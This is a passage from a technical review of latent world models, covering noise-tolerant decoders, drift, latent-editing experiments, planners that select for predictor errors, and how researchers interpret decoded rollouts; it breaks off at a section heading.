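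They also varied the context noise during rollouts, from 0 to 0.5, for several codecs (pairs of encoder and decoder). The noise level made almost no difference to the codec built on a frozen vision network, DINOv3, or to one whose encoder they had trained from scratch. It mattered only for a codec whose encoder was trained from scratch to imitate DINOv3's features. That codec's rollouts collapsed within 12 seconds when the past latents were clean, but a little noise prevented the collapse. The need for context noise therefore depends on the latent space.

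None of these decoders had been trained on noisy latents. With the frozen DINOv3 encoder, the pictures still kept their quality for five minutes, so clean long rollouts do not require noise training. However, FID would not detect a ball that looked realistic but was in the wrong place.

### How the latent space affects drift

The codec that reconstructed frames most accurately did not give the best rollouts. Hu and colleagues report a reconstruction PSNR of 32.2 dB for the encoder trained from scratch and 29.7 dB for frozen DINOv3, but after four seconds of rollout their FIDs were 22.5 and 10.7. Part of that gap preceded any prediction, because the reconstructions themselves had FIDs of 13.1 and 5.4. The growth in FID over time is better evidence about drift. Over five minutes, FID rose 1.7 times as much with the encoder trained from scratch as with DINOv3.

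Their explanation is that DINOv3 gives similar latents to similar states, so a wrong prediction "stays valid and is absorbed". They did not test this directly. If it is right, errors that would produce off-distribution latents in a worse latent space produce ordinary latents of the wrong state in a good one. The decoder would draw these cleanly, so training it on noisy latents would not help.

Scardecchia and Yang (2026), in *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents*, fine-tuned an image autoencoder on robot videos, sometimes with an extra objective that rewards predictable latents, and trained the same kind of world model on each result. When they matched the autoencoders for reconstruction quality, one such objective, predicting the next latent, lowered the world model's pixel error by 3 percent in familiar settings, 14 percent on unfamiliar robot setups and about 10 percent at the end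 of long rollouts. With this objective, the autoencoder needed about 35 times as many updates to reach the same reconstruction quality as without it.

To reduce this drawback, they gave the decoder a past frame along with the latent, so the latent didn't have to store the unchanging background. The results below are for equal training budgets, with pixel errors multiplied by 1,000.

| Training objective and decoder | One-step latent error | Pixel error, familiar settings | Pixel error, end of long rollouts |
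|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction, ordinary decoder | 0.232 | 14.34 | 47.93 |
| Reconstruction, decoder with past frame | 0.212 | 14.00 | 44.61 |
| Also infer the action, decoder with past frame | 0.155 | 13.07 | 39.39 |
| Also predict the next latent, decoder with past frame | 0.046 | 14.28 | 39.08 |

From the first row to the last, the latent error fell by 80 percent, but the pixel error in familiar settings hardly changed. Switching to a latent space with a smaller latent error therefore does not guarantee a more accurate picture. One likely reason is that latents become easier to predict partly because they hold less information.

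The past frame also makes the decoded pictures harder to interpret. During a rollout, this decoder receives the real first frame at every step, and it relied on that frame more as the pressure for predictable latents increased. A correct background may therefore have been copied from that frame, and the latent may not contain it at all. Adding the past frame alone lowered the pixel error on unfamiliar setups by 13 percent. But when a vision-language model judged robot policies from the decoded rollouts, its success rates agreed with real ones no better than with the ordinary decoder (correlation 0.49, against 0.51).

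Nilaksh, Jha and colleagues found a similar separation in *Reconstruction or Semantics?*, which compared six encoders on robot videos. A robot policy acting on the decoded pictures did worse with two encoders trained for reconstruction than with encoders trained to recognise content. A larger predictor narrowed that gap, and they attribute the improvement to better pictures. A planner that searched for actions directly in the latents still did worse with the two reconstruction encoders.

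### Do prediction errors resemble random noise?

Noise training assumes that they do, at least roughly. The gains in FID only partly support this assumption. An image generator has no true picture to match, so an error along the set of encoded latents produces another realistic image, and FID doesn't penalise it. Zheng and colleagues' result therefore shows that generated latents contain errors that noise training helps with, but it is little evidence of how much of a world model's error is of that kind.

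Measurements of world models suggest that much of their error is unlike random noise. DINO-WM's errors were concentrated in a few patches, whereas random noise would spread them evenly. The simulated spring's swing shrank and the recurrent models returned to familiar latents, and both were coherent changes to a different state. Errors also persist from one step to the next, while the training program draws new noise for every latent.

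Training a decoder on noisy latents does not protect against an error along the set. Suppose the true state in the two-pixel example is t = 0.5 and the rollout ends at (0.9, 0). The decoder trained with σ = 0.1 draws the picture for about t = 0.87. The drop from 0.9 to 0.87 is a slight loss of contrast, and it would be the same proportion whatever the true state was. A decoder that drew 0.5 would be correcting the predictor's error, which rollout training can teach it to do.

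Even an error that leads away from the set of encoded latents may fall outside the range the noise covers. In the 192-number latent, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 has a total length of about 1.4 but typically moves the latent only about 0.1 in any one direction. A prediction error of length 1.4 in a single direction is therefore 14 times the noise's standard deviation in that direction. The linear decoder would still ignore it, because w = 0 at every distance. A real decoder has learned to ignore such a direction only near the encoded latents, and its output further out depends on how it extrapolates.

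Researchers could check the premise by rotating real prediction errors to random directions, keeping their lengths the same, and decoding both versions. If the two kinds of error damaged the picture differently, random noise would be a poor substitute for the predictor's errors.

Some designers of tokenizers (encoders and decoders built for image generators) have tried more realistic disturbances. *Robust Latent Matters* (2025), which uses latents made of discrete codes, swaps randomly chosen codes for near neighbours in the codebook to imitate a generator that picks a slightly wrong code. Qiu and colleagues also used synthetic disturbances in their main training, before fine-tuning the decoder on generated latents. *Latent Denoising Makes Good Tokenizers* (2025) blends latents with noise and hides parts of them. Swapping neighbouring codes comes closer to a real sampling error, but it can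 teach the decoder to draw the same picture for two codes that represent different things.

In tokenizers like these, the encoder may also adapt to the noise. *How to Train Your Latent Diffusion Language Model* (2026), which adds noise to the decoder's input in a text model, reports that the noise forces the latents to spread out. If the encoder doubles the distances between its latents, the noise becomes half as large relative to those distances, so σ alone doesn't determine how much relative noise the decoder learns to tolerate. A post hoc decoder avoids this because its encoder is frozen.

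### What tolerance costs the viewer

A noise-tolerant decoder turns different latents into similar pictures, which helps with making images but makes faults harder to detect. In Liu, Qin and colleagues' test at a noise level of 0.1, the original decoder had about four times the squared error of the one fine-tuned at random noise levels. Much of that extra error is visible damage that could have alerted a viewer. The more often noise training makes off-distribution latents look clean, the less a viewer can infer from a clean picture about whether its latent is in-distribution.

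Losing this information matters less if the rest of the model tolerates noise equally well. In the two-pixel example, training the predictor on noisy inputs drives b and c, its coefficients for the second coordinate, to zero, just as training the decoder on noisy latents drives w to zero. The second coordinate then has no effect on later states, so a decoder that omits it hides nothing about them.

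A planner that measures distances between latents would still count it, as with the pinned block whose latent lay outside the circle.

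## Intervention studies: edited latents and latents chosen by a planner

Deliberate edits and planning can produce unusual latents, as can a predictor's accumulated errors. Researchers edit latents to see what the model would expect if the scene were different, and planners search thousands of rollouts for the one with the most promising result. Both processes select latents for their effects, so these latents may be less typical than those in an ordinary rollout.

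### Common ways to edit a latent

Suppose someone wants to know what a Push-T model would predict if the block were further to the left. In a simulator, they can move the block, render a new frame and encode it to get an ordinary latent. A recording of a real robot contains no such frame, so they have to edit the latent directly.

Editing can also show whether the model uses a fact that a probe finds in its latents. Bao (2026), in *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts*, searched untrained DreamerV3 models with random weights and found functions of the latent that correlated with a pendulum's energy at up to 0.908. Recovering the energy from a latent is therefore weak evidence that the predictor relies on it. Changing the latent and running the predictor tests this more directly.

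The simplest edit adds a fixed vector to a latent. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (2026) describes such edits to IRIS, a world model trained on the video game Breakout. Larger shifts along a probe's direction produced larger changes in the predictions (correlation of at least 0.96). The study measured these changes by KL divergence, which shows how much the predictions changed but not whether they changed as they would have if the ball had really moved.

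Adding a fixed vector may also have different effects on different latents. On the pinned block's circle, adding (−0.134, 0.5) turns a block at 0 degrees by exactly 30 degrees, but it has a different effect on blocks at other angles.

| Starting angle | Edited latent | Distance from the centre | New angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | (0.87, 0.50) | 1.00 | 30° |
| 90° | (−0.13, 1.50) | 1.51 | 95° |
| 180° | (−1.13, 0.50) | 1.24 | 156° |

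The encoder could produce only the first edited latent. A decoder that responded only to the vector's direction would draw a crisp T in every row, and the T in the last row would be turned 24 degrees the wrong way.

Another common edit swaps part of one latent into another. Taking the first coordinate of (1, 0) and the second of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre, while the original points are both 1 from it. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove that swapping coordinates between two points in a filled disc can produce a point outside it, and that the same is true of every shape except a box aligned with the coordinates. They also measured three common editing methods and found that each produced latents that differed from natural ones by more than natural latents differ from each other.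 They do not conclude that the methods are invalid, because some of these differences are harmless.

### Holding a pendulum's energy constant

A third kind of edit moves the latent back towards satisfying a constraint. Bao trained three DreamerV3 world models on video of a frictionless pendulum, without actions or physical labels. Such a pendulum conserves energy, so an accurate rollout should too.

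Bao took the 12 directions along which the model's memory h varied most and searched for a polynomial C of these coordinates that stayed almost constant within each recorded swing but differed between swings. Bao then chose among the best candidates by how well they fitted the predictor's own motion. The search used no measurements of the pendulum, yet the resulting polynomials correlated with its true energy at 0.967 to 0.975. In three models trained on a damped pendulum, which has no such constant, the correlations were below 0.1.

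When the frictionless models ran on their own predictions, C drifted. Bao therefore edited the latent at every imagined step:

z ← z − α·(C(z) − C₀)·∇C(z)/‖∇C(z)‖²

C₀ is the value of C at the start of the rollout. The gradient ∇C points in the direction that raises C fastest, so if C is too high, the edit moves the latent the opposite way. At the strongest setting, α = 0.4, each edit removes roughly 40 percent of the deviation. The predictor and decoder stayed unchanged.

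For comparison, Bao drew 20 random polynomials from the same family and applied each to all three models. The table gives the change in pixel error over 50 imagined steps at the strongest setting.

| Constraint | Change in pixel error |
|---|---|
| Recovered energy, three frictionless models | −2.9%, −3.3%, −3.5% |
| Random polynomials, 60 tests | +53.9% (median) |
| Polynomial recovered from the damped models | +0.5% |

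In the random control, tying a rollout to an arbitrary constraint didn't usually help. On two of the models, none of the 20 random polynomials did better than the recovered one. On the third, however, 7 of the 20 lowered the error, the best by 21.9 percent, compared with 2.9 percent for the recovered energy. Bao has no explanation for this. Bao fitted C on the same 52 recordings used to test the edit, so the gain on new recordings could be smaller.

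Bao's control also doesn't ensure that the random edits are the same size as the energy edits. The random polynomials have the same norm as the recovered one, presumably measured on their coefficients, but multiplying C by 10 leaves the edit unchanged because the factor cancels in the formula. The length of the edit depends on how far C has drifted relative to its gradient. A random polynomial will normally change even during a perfectly accurate swing, so the formula keeps pulling the latent away from where it should be. The random edits were therefore probably much larger than the energy edits, as well as pointing in worse directions.

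In another experiment, which suggests how much size matters, Bao pushed a latent once along its most variable direction and measured the effect on the rollout's error.

| Length of push, relative to the latent | Change in error |
|---|---|
| 5% | −0.5% |
| 10% | +3.1% |
| 25% | +18.1% |
| 50% | +46.4% |
| 100% | +128.8% |

A fairer control would move the latent in a random direction by the same distance as each energy edit. If these random edits raised the error by only 1 or 2 percent, the recovered constraint would still be better, but by a much smaller margin than readers would infer from the +53.9 percent figure.

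### What the pendulum result leaves open about the decoder

The decoder stayed the same, so it can't have learned to correct the predictor's errors, as a decoder trained on rollouts might. The lower error must come from the edited latents. They may represent the true swing more accurately, or they may be more like the latents the decoder was trained on, so that it decodes them more accurately.

The first explanation is plausible, because when energy is lost, the result may be ordinary latents for a smaller swing, as with the simulated spring. Restoring the energy would then mostly correct latents that encode the wrong state. But Bao fitted C only on encoded latents, so its values elsewhere are as arbitrary as a decoder's, and the edit may not move latents back towards the encoded set. Comparing the edited latents with encodings of the real frames would show whether the edit had moved them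 closer to the true states.

The random constraints may also push latents to places where the decoder's output is arbitrary, so part of the +53.9 percent could be decoding error. Applying a random edit only to the last latent, just before decoding, would give some idea of how large that part is, because the predictor would never receive the edited latent.

### One edit, followed by a free-running rollout

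Bao repeated the edit at every step. Editing once and letting the predictor continue is a more natural way to answer a "what if" question. Yang Liu and Yuming Chen (2026) tried this in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, with two discs that move and collide in a flat arena. Their recurrent model received noisy values for the discs' positions and speeds, not images, and kept a latent of 192 numbers.

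The researchers collected pairs of histories that were identical until one disc's velocity changed, and recorded how the latents differed. Four directions were enough to capture the useful part of these differences. A fitted formula then turned a requested change of velocity into an edit along those directions. After one edit, the model ran for 12 steps with no further input and followed the intended trajectory closely enough to pass the study's tests. These included comparisons with no edit, random edits and edits aimed at the wrong target.

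Edits to a disc's position failed the corresponding tests of specificity, which is discouraging for anyone who wants to know where the block would go if it started elsewhere. The velocity edits succeeded, but the training data already included trajectories with altered velocities, an advantage most world models lack.

Francisco, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Recovered or Memorized?*, tested edits on states outside the training data. They trained 35 TD-MPC2 models to swing up a pendulum, with seven settings and five random seeds for each. They then replaced part of an encoded latent, within a subspace chosen to capture how the encoder responds to changes of state. They ran the model forward, converted its latents into observations with a fitted linear map, and compared the effect of the edit with a simulator's response to the corresponding change:

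relative error = ‖model's response − simulator's response‖ / ‖simulator's response‖

(A small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) A model that did not respond at all would score 1.

| Steps after the edit | Range of average errors across the seven settings |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.84 to 1.05 |
| 10 | 1.29 to 1.61 |
| 25 | 1.73 to 2.27 |

At 10 steps, every setting did worse than a model that ignored the edit. Yet six of the seven, also at 10 steps, predicted unedited trajectories significantly better than the best of several simple baselines, which included copying the nearest recorded trajectory. Accurate rollouts without edits therefore don't guarantee a sensible response to an edit.

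A response can be meaningful and still have an error above 1. One in the right direction but two and a half times the right size would score 1.5, while one of the right size in an unrelated direction would score about 1.4. The linear map may also have converted the edited latents badly. Francisco and colleagues fitted it on encoded latents of unusually fast pendulums, and they caution that relevant dynamics may lie outside their chosen subspace or need a nonlinear readout. They also deliberately tested unfamiliar states, so the result doesn't rule out better responses to edits within the range of the training data.

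### When an off-distribution edit misleads

An edit can produce exactly the expected result through a route that the model never uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give an example with three hidden units. The network turns an input x into (x, 0, x) and computes its output as

output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

So the output equals x, and the value normally passes through h₃. The latent for x = 1 is (1, 0, 1). Replacing its component along the direction (1, 1, 0) with that of the latent for x = 5 gives (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2·2 + 1 = 5, as if the edit had changed the stored input, but h₃ is still 1. The edit worked by raising h₂ to 2, though h₂ is zero for every real input.

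Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2, a language model. In one layer, an edit along a single optimised direction moved the model's preference between two names by 46.7 percent of its original size. Replacing the layer's whole activation moved it by 8 percent in the opposite direction. When they removed the part of the edit direction that does not affect the layer's output, the effect fell to 13.5 percent, which suggested that the edit had depended on a pathway that is normally inactive.

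Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that this check can reject genuine directions. In the three-unit example, it would remove 80 percent of the effect of editing h₃, the unit that carries the value. They also note that the GPT-2 edit changed the predicted name in only 4.2 percent of cases, and they regard such effects as a normal result of how networks distribute information. Their objection gives reason to trust the check less, but the danger remains because no input produces the latent (3, 2, 1).

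The same thing can happen with a world model and its decoder. Suppose a latent (p, q) stores the block's position twice, so that p = q in every encoded latent. The decoder uses only p and the predictor uses only q, and neither makes any error on real data. Someone edits (100, 100) until the picture shows the block at 120, and gets (120, 100). Changing q doesn't affect the picture, so an algorithm that optimises the edit by the picture alone gets no signal to change q. If nothing touches the block, the predictor then returns (100, 100), and the block jumps back in the next frame. A planner whose goal latent is (120, 120) would score the edited latent as 20 away from the goal, even though the picture appears to show the block at the goal.

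Grant and colleagues call a departure harmless when it lies in directions that don't affect the later computation, but they stress that this depends on the researcher's claim. If a third coordinate affected neither the decoder nor the predictor, a departure along it would be harmless to claims about the rollout, but not to claims about a planner that measures distances between latents.

An edit can also appear harmless until the situation changes. Grant and colleagues call such delayed effects dormant, and contact in Push-T is an obvious case. If the predictor leaves both copies of the position unchanged until something touches the block, (120, 100) will give a stable picture of a block at 120. The conflict appears only when the dot reaches one of the two places, so a test in which the dot stays away from both would miss it.

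Distance from the encoded latents may not separate harmful edits from harmless ones. Beiming Liu and Minjie Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested this by planting hidden routes in four language models. The routes were inactive on every test prompt, so the researchers knew exactly which successful edits depended on them. On a pronoun task, distance to the nearest natural latent identified these edits worse than chance (AUC 0.21 to 0.46), because they were often closer to natural latents than the other edits were.

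A test of units later in the network worked better. It restricts each unit to its range in natural runs and measures how much of the edit's effect disappears. Its AUC was 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted route pushed individual units out of their normal range, but it was much less reliable when only the combination of units was unusual. Optimised edits were especially likely to work through planted routes. On the pronoun task, 81 to 100 percent of their successes came mainly through planted routes that could be detected from individual units.

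These figures don't show how common the problem is in ordinary networks. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models without planted routes, at most 0.8 percent of successful edits relied on units outside their normal range. In another language model, Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30 percent for one kind of restricted search. World models may differ from these, but the result is a reason to test how the predictor responds to an edited latent, even one close to the encoded latents.

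### How a planner selects for the predictor's errors

A planner affects latents indirectly, by changing the actions that lead to them, and keeps the action sequences with the best predicted outcomes. Suppose 300 plans would all end at a distance of 1 from the goal, and the predictor's estimates of that distance have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The plan with the lowest estimate would typically have a predicted distance of about 0.71, and the planner would choose it only because its error lowered the estimate the most.

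You, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models*, derive a bound on the harm this can do. Let g be the largest difference between predicted and true cost among the candidate plans. The planner picks the plan with the lowest predicted cost, so

true cost of the chosen plan ≤ its predicted cost + g ≤ predicted cost of the best plan + g ≤ true cost of the best plan + 2g

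The chosen plan is therefore at most 2g worse than the best one. The average error on recorded data does not limit g if some candidate plans lead outside that data. Underestimates are the main danger because they make bad plans look better than they are. You et al. call a badly underestimated plan a hole. Overestimating a bad plan does no harm, but overestimating the best one can make the planner miss it.

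Their experiments fit this account, but they are small. On Push-T, three models trained with different random seeds had validation losses of 0.0089 to 0.0103 and success rates of 78 to 92 percent. Across all runs on two tasks, the rank correlation between loss and success was 0.024. A score for how well rollouts matched reality on states the planner could reach had a correlation of 0.62 with success. Because the losses were so similar, a strong correlation between loss and success was unlikely. The result shows that a low loss doesn't guarantee good plans, but it doesn't show that loss is always uninformative. Choosing models by the rollout score gave no improvement over choosing them by success.

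How a planner searches affects how many such errors it finds. In *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025) compared two planners on DINO-WM. One samples many plans and keeps the best, as in the earlier Push-T example. The other uses the gradient of the predicted cost to adjust the actions a little at a time, bringing the last predicted latent closer to the goal. They ran the plans in a simulator, computed the true cost from the encoded final frame, and subtracted the predicted cost. In a maze task, this gap grew steadily during gradient planning but was almost zero with sampling.

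They then tried two remedies. One added the gradient planner's own action sequences to the training data and used the simulator to compute the correct outcomes. The other, adversarial training, made small changes to latents and actions in the directions that most increased the prediction error, and trained the predictor to return the original next latent. The table gives success rates in percent.

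| Task | Gradient planner | After training on its own plans | After adversarial training | Sampling planner, original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 76 | 76 | 92 | 92 |
| Maze | 68 | 88 | 98 | 92 |
| Wall with a door | 80 | 80 | 96 | 82 |

Adversarial training reduced the gap between predicted and true cost, while training on the planner's own sequences did not. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that missing data does not necessarily cause the gap, and that gradient planning needs a cost that changes smoothly with the actions. Their conclusion is reasonable, but the test doesn't rule out missing data. The researchers trained on the planner's sequences for only one pass. After retraining, the planner also searches a new model and may find new errors. Adversarial training also trains the predictor to turn slightly unfamiliar latents into ordinary ones, so part of its benefit may come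 from keeping rollouts near the encoded set.

Sampling isn't always safe either. In the earlier comparison of planning costs on Push-T, predicted latents ranked a sampling planner's candidates much worse than encoded latents of the real outcomes did. *Skill-JEPA* (2026) explains why the danger may grow during a search. Its bound limits the average error on the first candidates to the error on the training data plus a penalty for how much the candidates' actions differ from those in the training data. The bound no longer applies directly once the planner starts to refine its candidates.

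### What the picture of a chosen plan shows

Researchers often decode the plan that the planner selected. The last picture will tend to resemble the goal whether or not the plan would work, because the planner selects a plan whose last predicted latent is close to the goal latent, and a smooth decoder produces similar pictures from similar latents. The picture should also be clean, because the goal latent comes from a real image. If the predictor wrongly predicts that the plan ends near the goal, the picture will match the latent but not what would actually happen. Unfamiliar latents are more likely earlier in the rollout, where the planner isn't trying to match an encoded latent.

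A learned reward or cost estimate is not a fully independent check on the picture, because it may have the same weakness as the decoder. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) describes a planning cost fitted only to pairs of encoded frames. With one world model, the cost's error rose by 3 percent when it scored imagined latents instead. With another, whose one-step prediction error was about 3.5 times as large, the error rose by 74 percent. Fitting the cost on both kinds of latent reduced the 74 percent increase to 11 percent. The problem had not appeared in the world model the researchers used to develop the method.

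### What an editing study should report

Readers first need to know how long an edit is, preferably alongside how far latents normally move in one step. The distance from the edited latent to the nearest encoded ones is also useful, although it can't show that the edit is harmless. If researchers move the edited latent back towards familiar ones before decoding it, for example with a learned score, they should report the latent that the predictor finally receives.

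Comparing an edit with random edits of equal length shows whether its direction matters, but one or two random edits are not enough. In Bao's three models, pushes of the same length did between 13.5 and 118.8 times as much damage in the most sensitive direction as in the least sensitive. The directions in which latents varied most tended to be less sensitive over 40 steps, so expressing an edit in standard deviations would not solve the problem. A study should therefore report the spread of results from many random directions and include an edit aimed at the wrong target.

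The predictor's response needs its own test. If an edit moves the Push-T block from 100 to 120, researchers can run two rollouts from the edited latent, one sending the dot to 120 and the other sending it to 100. The block should move only when the dot goes to 120. They can also check whether the reward estimate or the distance to a goal latent changes as it would for a block at 120. With a simulator, they can place the block at 120, encode that frame and run the same actions from it. If the edited rollout diverges from the simulator-based one as soon as the dot makes contact, the picture of the moved block did not reliably show what the model would predict.

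## Case reports: how researchers have read decoded rollouts

Papers on world models usually print a few decoded rollouts and a sentence or two on what the authors see in them. Each figure is a case report, a detailed account of one rollout. Readers tend to remember the pictures, so it matters whether the authors' conclusions follow from them.

### Three rows of pictures

*LePlanner* (Bansal, Naphade and colleagues, 2026) documents its decoded pictures unusually well. The researchers trained a controller that plans with a frozen LeWorldModel. The controller proposes 25 actions in five blocks of five, uses the model to predict the result, and revises the plan three times. The researchers then trained post hoc decoders, which the controller never uses, for Push-T and for TwoRooms, a task in which a dot must go through a doorway to reach a target.

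The rollout figures have three rows. The "actual" row shows the simulator's frames. The "re-encoded" row, a control, shows those frames after they have been encoded and decoded. The "imagined" row shows the decoded predictions for the same moments. If the re-encoded row is also blurry, blur in the imagined row need not come from the predictor.

The TwoRooms decoder is much more accurate than the Push-T decoder. On unseen TwoRooms episodes, it scored 54.8 dB, and its squared error was 324 times smaller than the error from always drawing the average frame. The ratio is more informative than the dB score because even the average frame gets the background right. On fresh Push-T frames, the decoder's error was only 3.7 times smaller than the average frame's. Bansal and colleagues therefore use its pictures to judge the block's position and angle, and warn against treating blur as evidence about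 the world model. The blur was probably avoidable, since the LeWorldModel decoder in *Mind the Gap* scored 36.89 dB on encoded Push-T frames, compared with about 29 dB for this decoder.

In the Push-T rollout, drift (here a mean squared difference between latents) grew smoothly over the five blocks, with values of 0.009, 0.029, 0.040, 0.063 and 0.074. In the decoded pictures, the imagined T-shaped object stayed close to the real one. Bansal and colleagues conclude that the prediction worsened gradually, and both the drift and the pictures support this.

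The TwoRooms rollout is harder to interpret. Drift was 0.101 after the first block, then jumped to 1.85. The imagined dot stalled at the dividing wall, while the real one went through the doorway. Bansal and colleagues say the model fails abruptly because its predictions change smoothly, which carries the dot across a wall that should stop it. But their figure shows the opposite error, with the imagined dot failing to go through an opening.

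According to the caption, only the first block is complete. The later blocks contain padding, so their drift isn't directly comparable with the first block's. The padding could also explain the stall. If it replaced some of the predictor's actions with zeros, there was little to move the imagined dot, and it might have stopped. Running the predictor on exactly the actions that the simulator executed would show whether the padding caused the stall.

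The controller's success rate is another reason to doubt that the predictor usually loses track of the dot after the first block. In this rollout, the controller carried out all five blocks before planning again, and the dot ended 15.5 pixels from the target, just inside the 16-pixel tolerance. Bansal and colleagues treat this narrow success as an argument for replanning. But the controller succeeded in all 50 TwoRooms test episodes when it executed whole plans this way.

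### What the re-encoded row can rule out

Bansal and colleagues make two claims that are not quite right. They attribute any difference between the actual and re-encoded rows to the decoder "and nothing else", and they attribute the remaining gap, between the re-encoded and imagined rows, to the world model alone.

The first claim overlooks the encoder, which may have discarded details, such as the floor's colour, that no decoder can reliably restore.

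The second claim assumes that the decoder makes the same error on imagined latents as on encoded ones. Let f(z) be a perfectly faithful picture of the latent z, and let δ(z) be the decoder's departure from it, so that dec(z) = f(z) + δ(z). The gap between the imagined and re-encoded rows is then

dec(ẑ) − dec(z) = [f(ẑ) − f(z)] + [δ(ẑ) − δ(z)]

The first bracket is the predictor's error as a faithful picture would show it. The second bracket is the change in the decoder's error between the two latents. The re-encoding control tests the decoder only on z. Its score of 54.8 dB means the decoder is very accurate on encoded latents, but the control doesn't measure δ(ẑ).

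The control can mislead, as the two-pixel decoders from the earlier example show. Suppose the correct latent is (0.5, 0) and the predictor returns (0.5, 2). The state is right, but the latent is off-distribution.

| Row | Decoder with w = (0.2, −0.2) | Decoder with w = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Actual | (0.5, −0.5) | (0.5, −0.5) |
| Re-encoded | (0.5, −0.5) | (0.5, −0.5) |
| Imagined | (0.9, −0.9) | (0.5, −0.5) |

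Both decoders pass the control perfectly, but each would mislead a viewer. The first makes the predicted state look wrong when the state coordinate is correct, and the second makes the prediction look perfect when the latent is 2 away from the correct one.

LePlanner's drift figures help because they don't depend on the decoder. They confirm that the later TwoRooms latents were far from the encoded ones, whether because of the predictor or the padding, but not that those latents represent a dot at the wall. Comparing them with encoded frames of known dot positions, as suggested earlier for Push-T, would test this, and it would be easy in TwoRooms because only the dot moves. If the closest encoded latent had the dot at the wall and was only a short distance away, the picture would probably be faithful.

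### A sharper block in the wrong place

A decoded rollout can also look better as the forecast gets worse. In *Rethinking Planning Recovery in Quantized Latent World Models*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) compressed several world models by storing most of their weights in 4 bits instead of 32. This shrank DINO-WM from 169 to 28 megabytes but introduced rounding errors. They gave the original and compressed versions the same three Push-T frames and the same recorded actions, then decoded five predicted steps from each with the original model's decoder, so any differences between the pictures came from the latents.

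In the version that rounded each weight to the nearest available value, the T-shaped block was distorted at first but became more coherent by the fifth step. The errors moved in opposite directions.

| Error | Step 1 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Latent, compared with the original model's prediction | 1.449 | 0.473 |
| Image, compared with the recorded frame | 0.00362 | 0.00600 |

Between the first frame and the last, the image error rose by two-thirds while the T's shape improved. A viewer who judged the rollout by the T's shape would have trusted the last frame most. This is the clearest example here of a picture looking better as the forecast got worse, but it is a single sequence.

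The two errors can move in opposite directions because they are measured against different things. The latents got closer to what the original model would have predicted, while the pictures got further from what happened. Li and colleagues don't report the original model's image error on this sequence, so some of the increase in image error may be the ordinary loss of accuracy over five predicted steps, which cover 25 simulator steps.

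Sharpening alone can also raise the image error. Suppose the decoder draws the block at half its normal contrast, in a place that doesn't overlap its true position. If leaving the block out of the picture gives a squared error of 1, the faint misplaced block adds a quarter, for a total of 1.25. Drawing it at full contrast in the same wrong place raises the total to 2, which is 60 percent higher, even though the forecast position hasn't changed. So the rise in image error doesn't prove that the T moved further from its true position, but it does show that a more coherent T doesn't mean a more accurate forecast.

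The predictor works from the three most recent latents. At the first step, all three come from the compressed encoder, but from the fourth step onwards they are all predictions. Li and colleagues suggest that the encoder's distortions then stop entering directly, so the T regains its shape while errors in its position and angle remain. If so, the encoded latents were unfamiliar to the decoder, which had trained on latents from the uncompressed encoder. The predictor would have brought them back towards familiar latents without correcting the state, much as the recurrent models did in *Biased Dreams*.

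This explanation is plausible, but the evidence they cite for the encoder's role comes from other models. In C-JEPA, which represents a scene as a small set of objects, adding compression errors to the encoder's output lowered planning success from 85.0 to 52.7 percent, while adding them only to the predictor's output left it at 84.7 percent. Researchers could test this on DINO-WM by combining the compressed predictor with the original encoder. If the explanation is right, the T should be coherent from the first step.

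### Missing and misplaced objects

In *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model*, Hegde, Popov and colleagues (2026) added moving distractors to several robot tasks. On Push-T, a dot followed a looping curve and a bar slid along the top edge. On Lift, in which a simulated arm picks up an object, two grey boxes wobbled. None of these affected the task. Their model predicts actions and future latents. They trained it without reconstructing pictures, so the encoder did not have to represent the distractors.

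They then trained a decoder on the frozen model and decoded five frames predicted using recorded actions. On Push-T, the T was in the right place but its angle was blurry. The blur also appeared in the frames before the prediction began, so the predictor may not have caused it. The distractors were almost entirely missing from the predicted frames. On Lift, the boxes were missing or in the wrong place.

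Hegde and colleagues take the missing distractors as further evidence that the model ignores them. They attribute the misplaced boxes to "the decoder hallucinating". But a distractor could disappear for several reasons, and each would need a different check.

| Possible cause | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The encoder never stored the distractor | Moving only the distractor in a real frame leaves the encoded latent almost unchanged |
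| The predictor lost it | Readouts find it in encoded latents, but even one retrained on imagined latents can't find it there |
| The decoder leaves it out | Another readout finds its position in encoded latents from which the decoder doesn't draw it |
| The decoder fails on imagined latents | It appears in re-encoded frames and disappears in imagined ones, but a retrained readout still finds it |

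The paper's probe results favour the first cause. Linear probes for the distractors' positions had an R² of 0 on both tasks (counting negative scores as 0), compared with 0.79 on Push-T and 0.86 on Lift for a model trained on reconstruction. This isn't conclusive, because a nonlinear probe might find positions that a linear one misses.

The pictures add less support than Hegde and colleagues suggest. A probe for the dot's position is penalised only for getting that position wrong, but leaving out a small dot barely increases a decoder's loss. The decoder may therefore omit the dot even when the latent contains its position. Pictures that consistently showed the dot in the right place would be much more informative, because the decoder would have to get that position from the latent.

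The same missing information could explain both the vanished dot and the misplaced boxes. If a latent contains no information about an object, a decoder trained on squared error does best by drawing the average of the possible pictures. A dot that travels widely might cover any given pixel 1 percent of the time, so its average has 1 percent of its normal contrast and is nearly invisible. A box that wobbles by less than its own width always covers the middle of its range, so its average is a solid box with soft edges, which a viewer would see as a box in slightly the wrong place.

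If this explanation is right, the decoder did as well as it could, and it should draw the box in the same place wherever the real box goes. This would be easy to check with a few frames. If the drawn box moved but didn't follow the real one, averaging could not explain the error, and the problem would be in either the imagined latents or the decoder's response to them.

### Good pictures from models that plan badly

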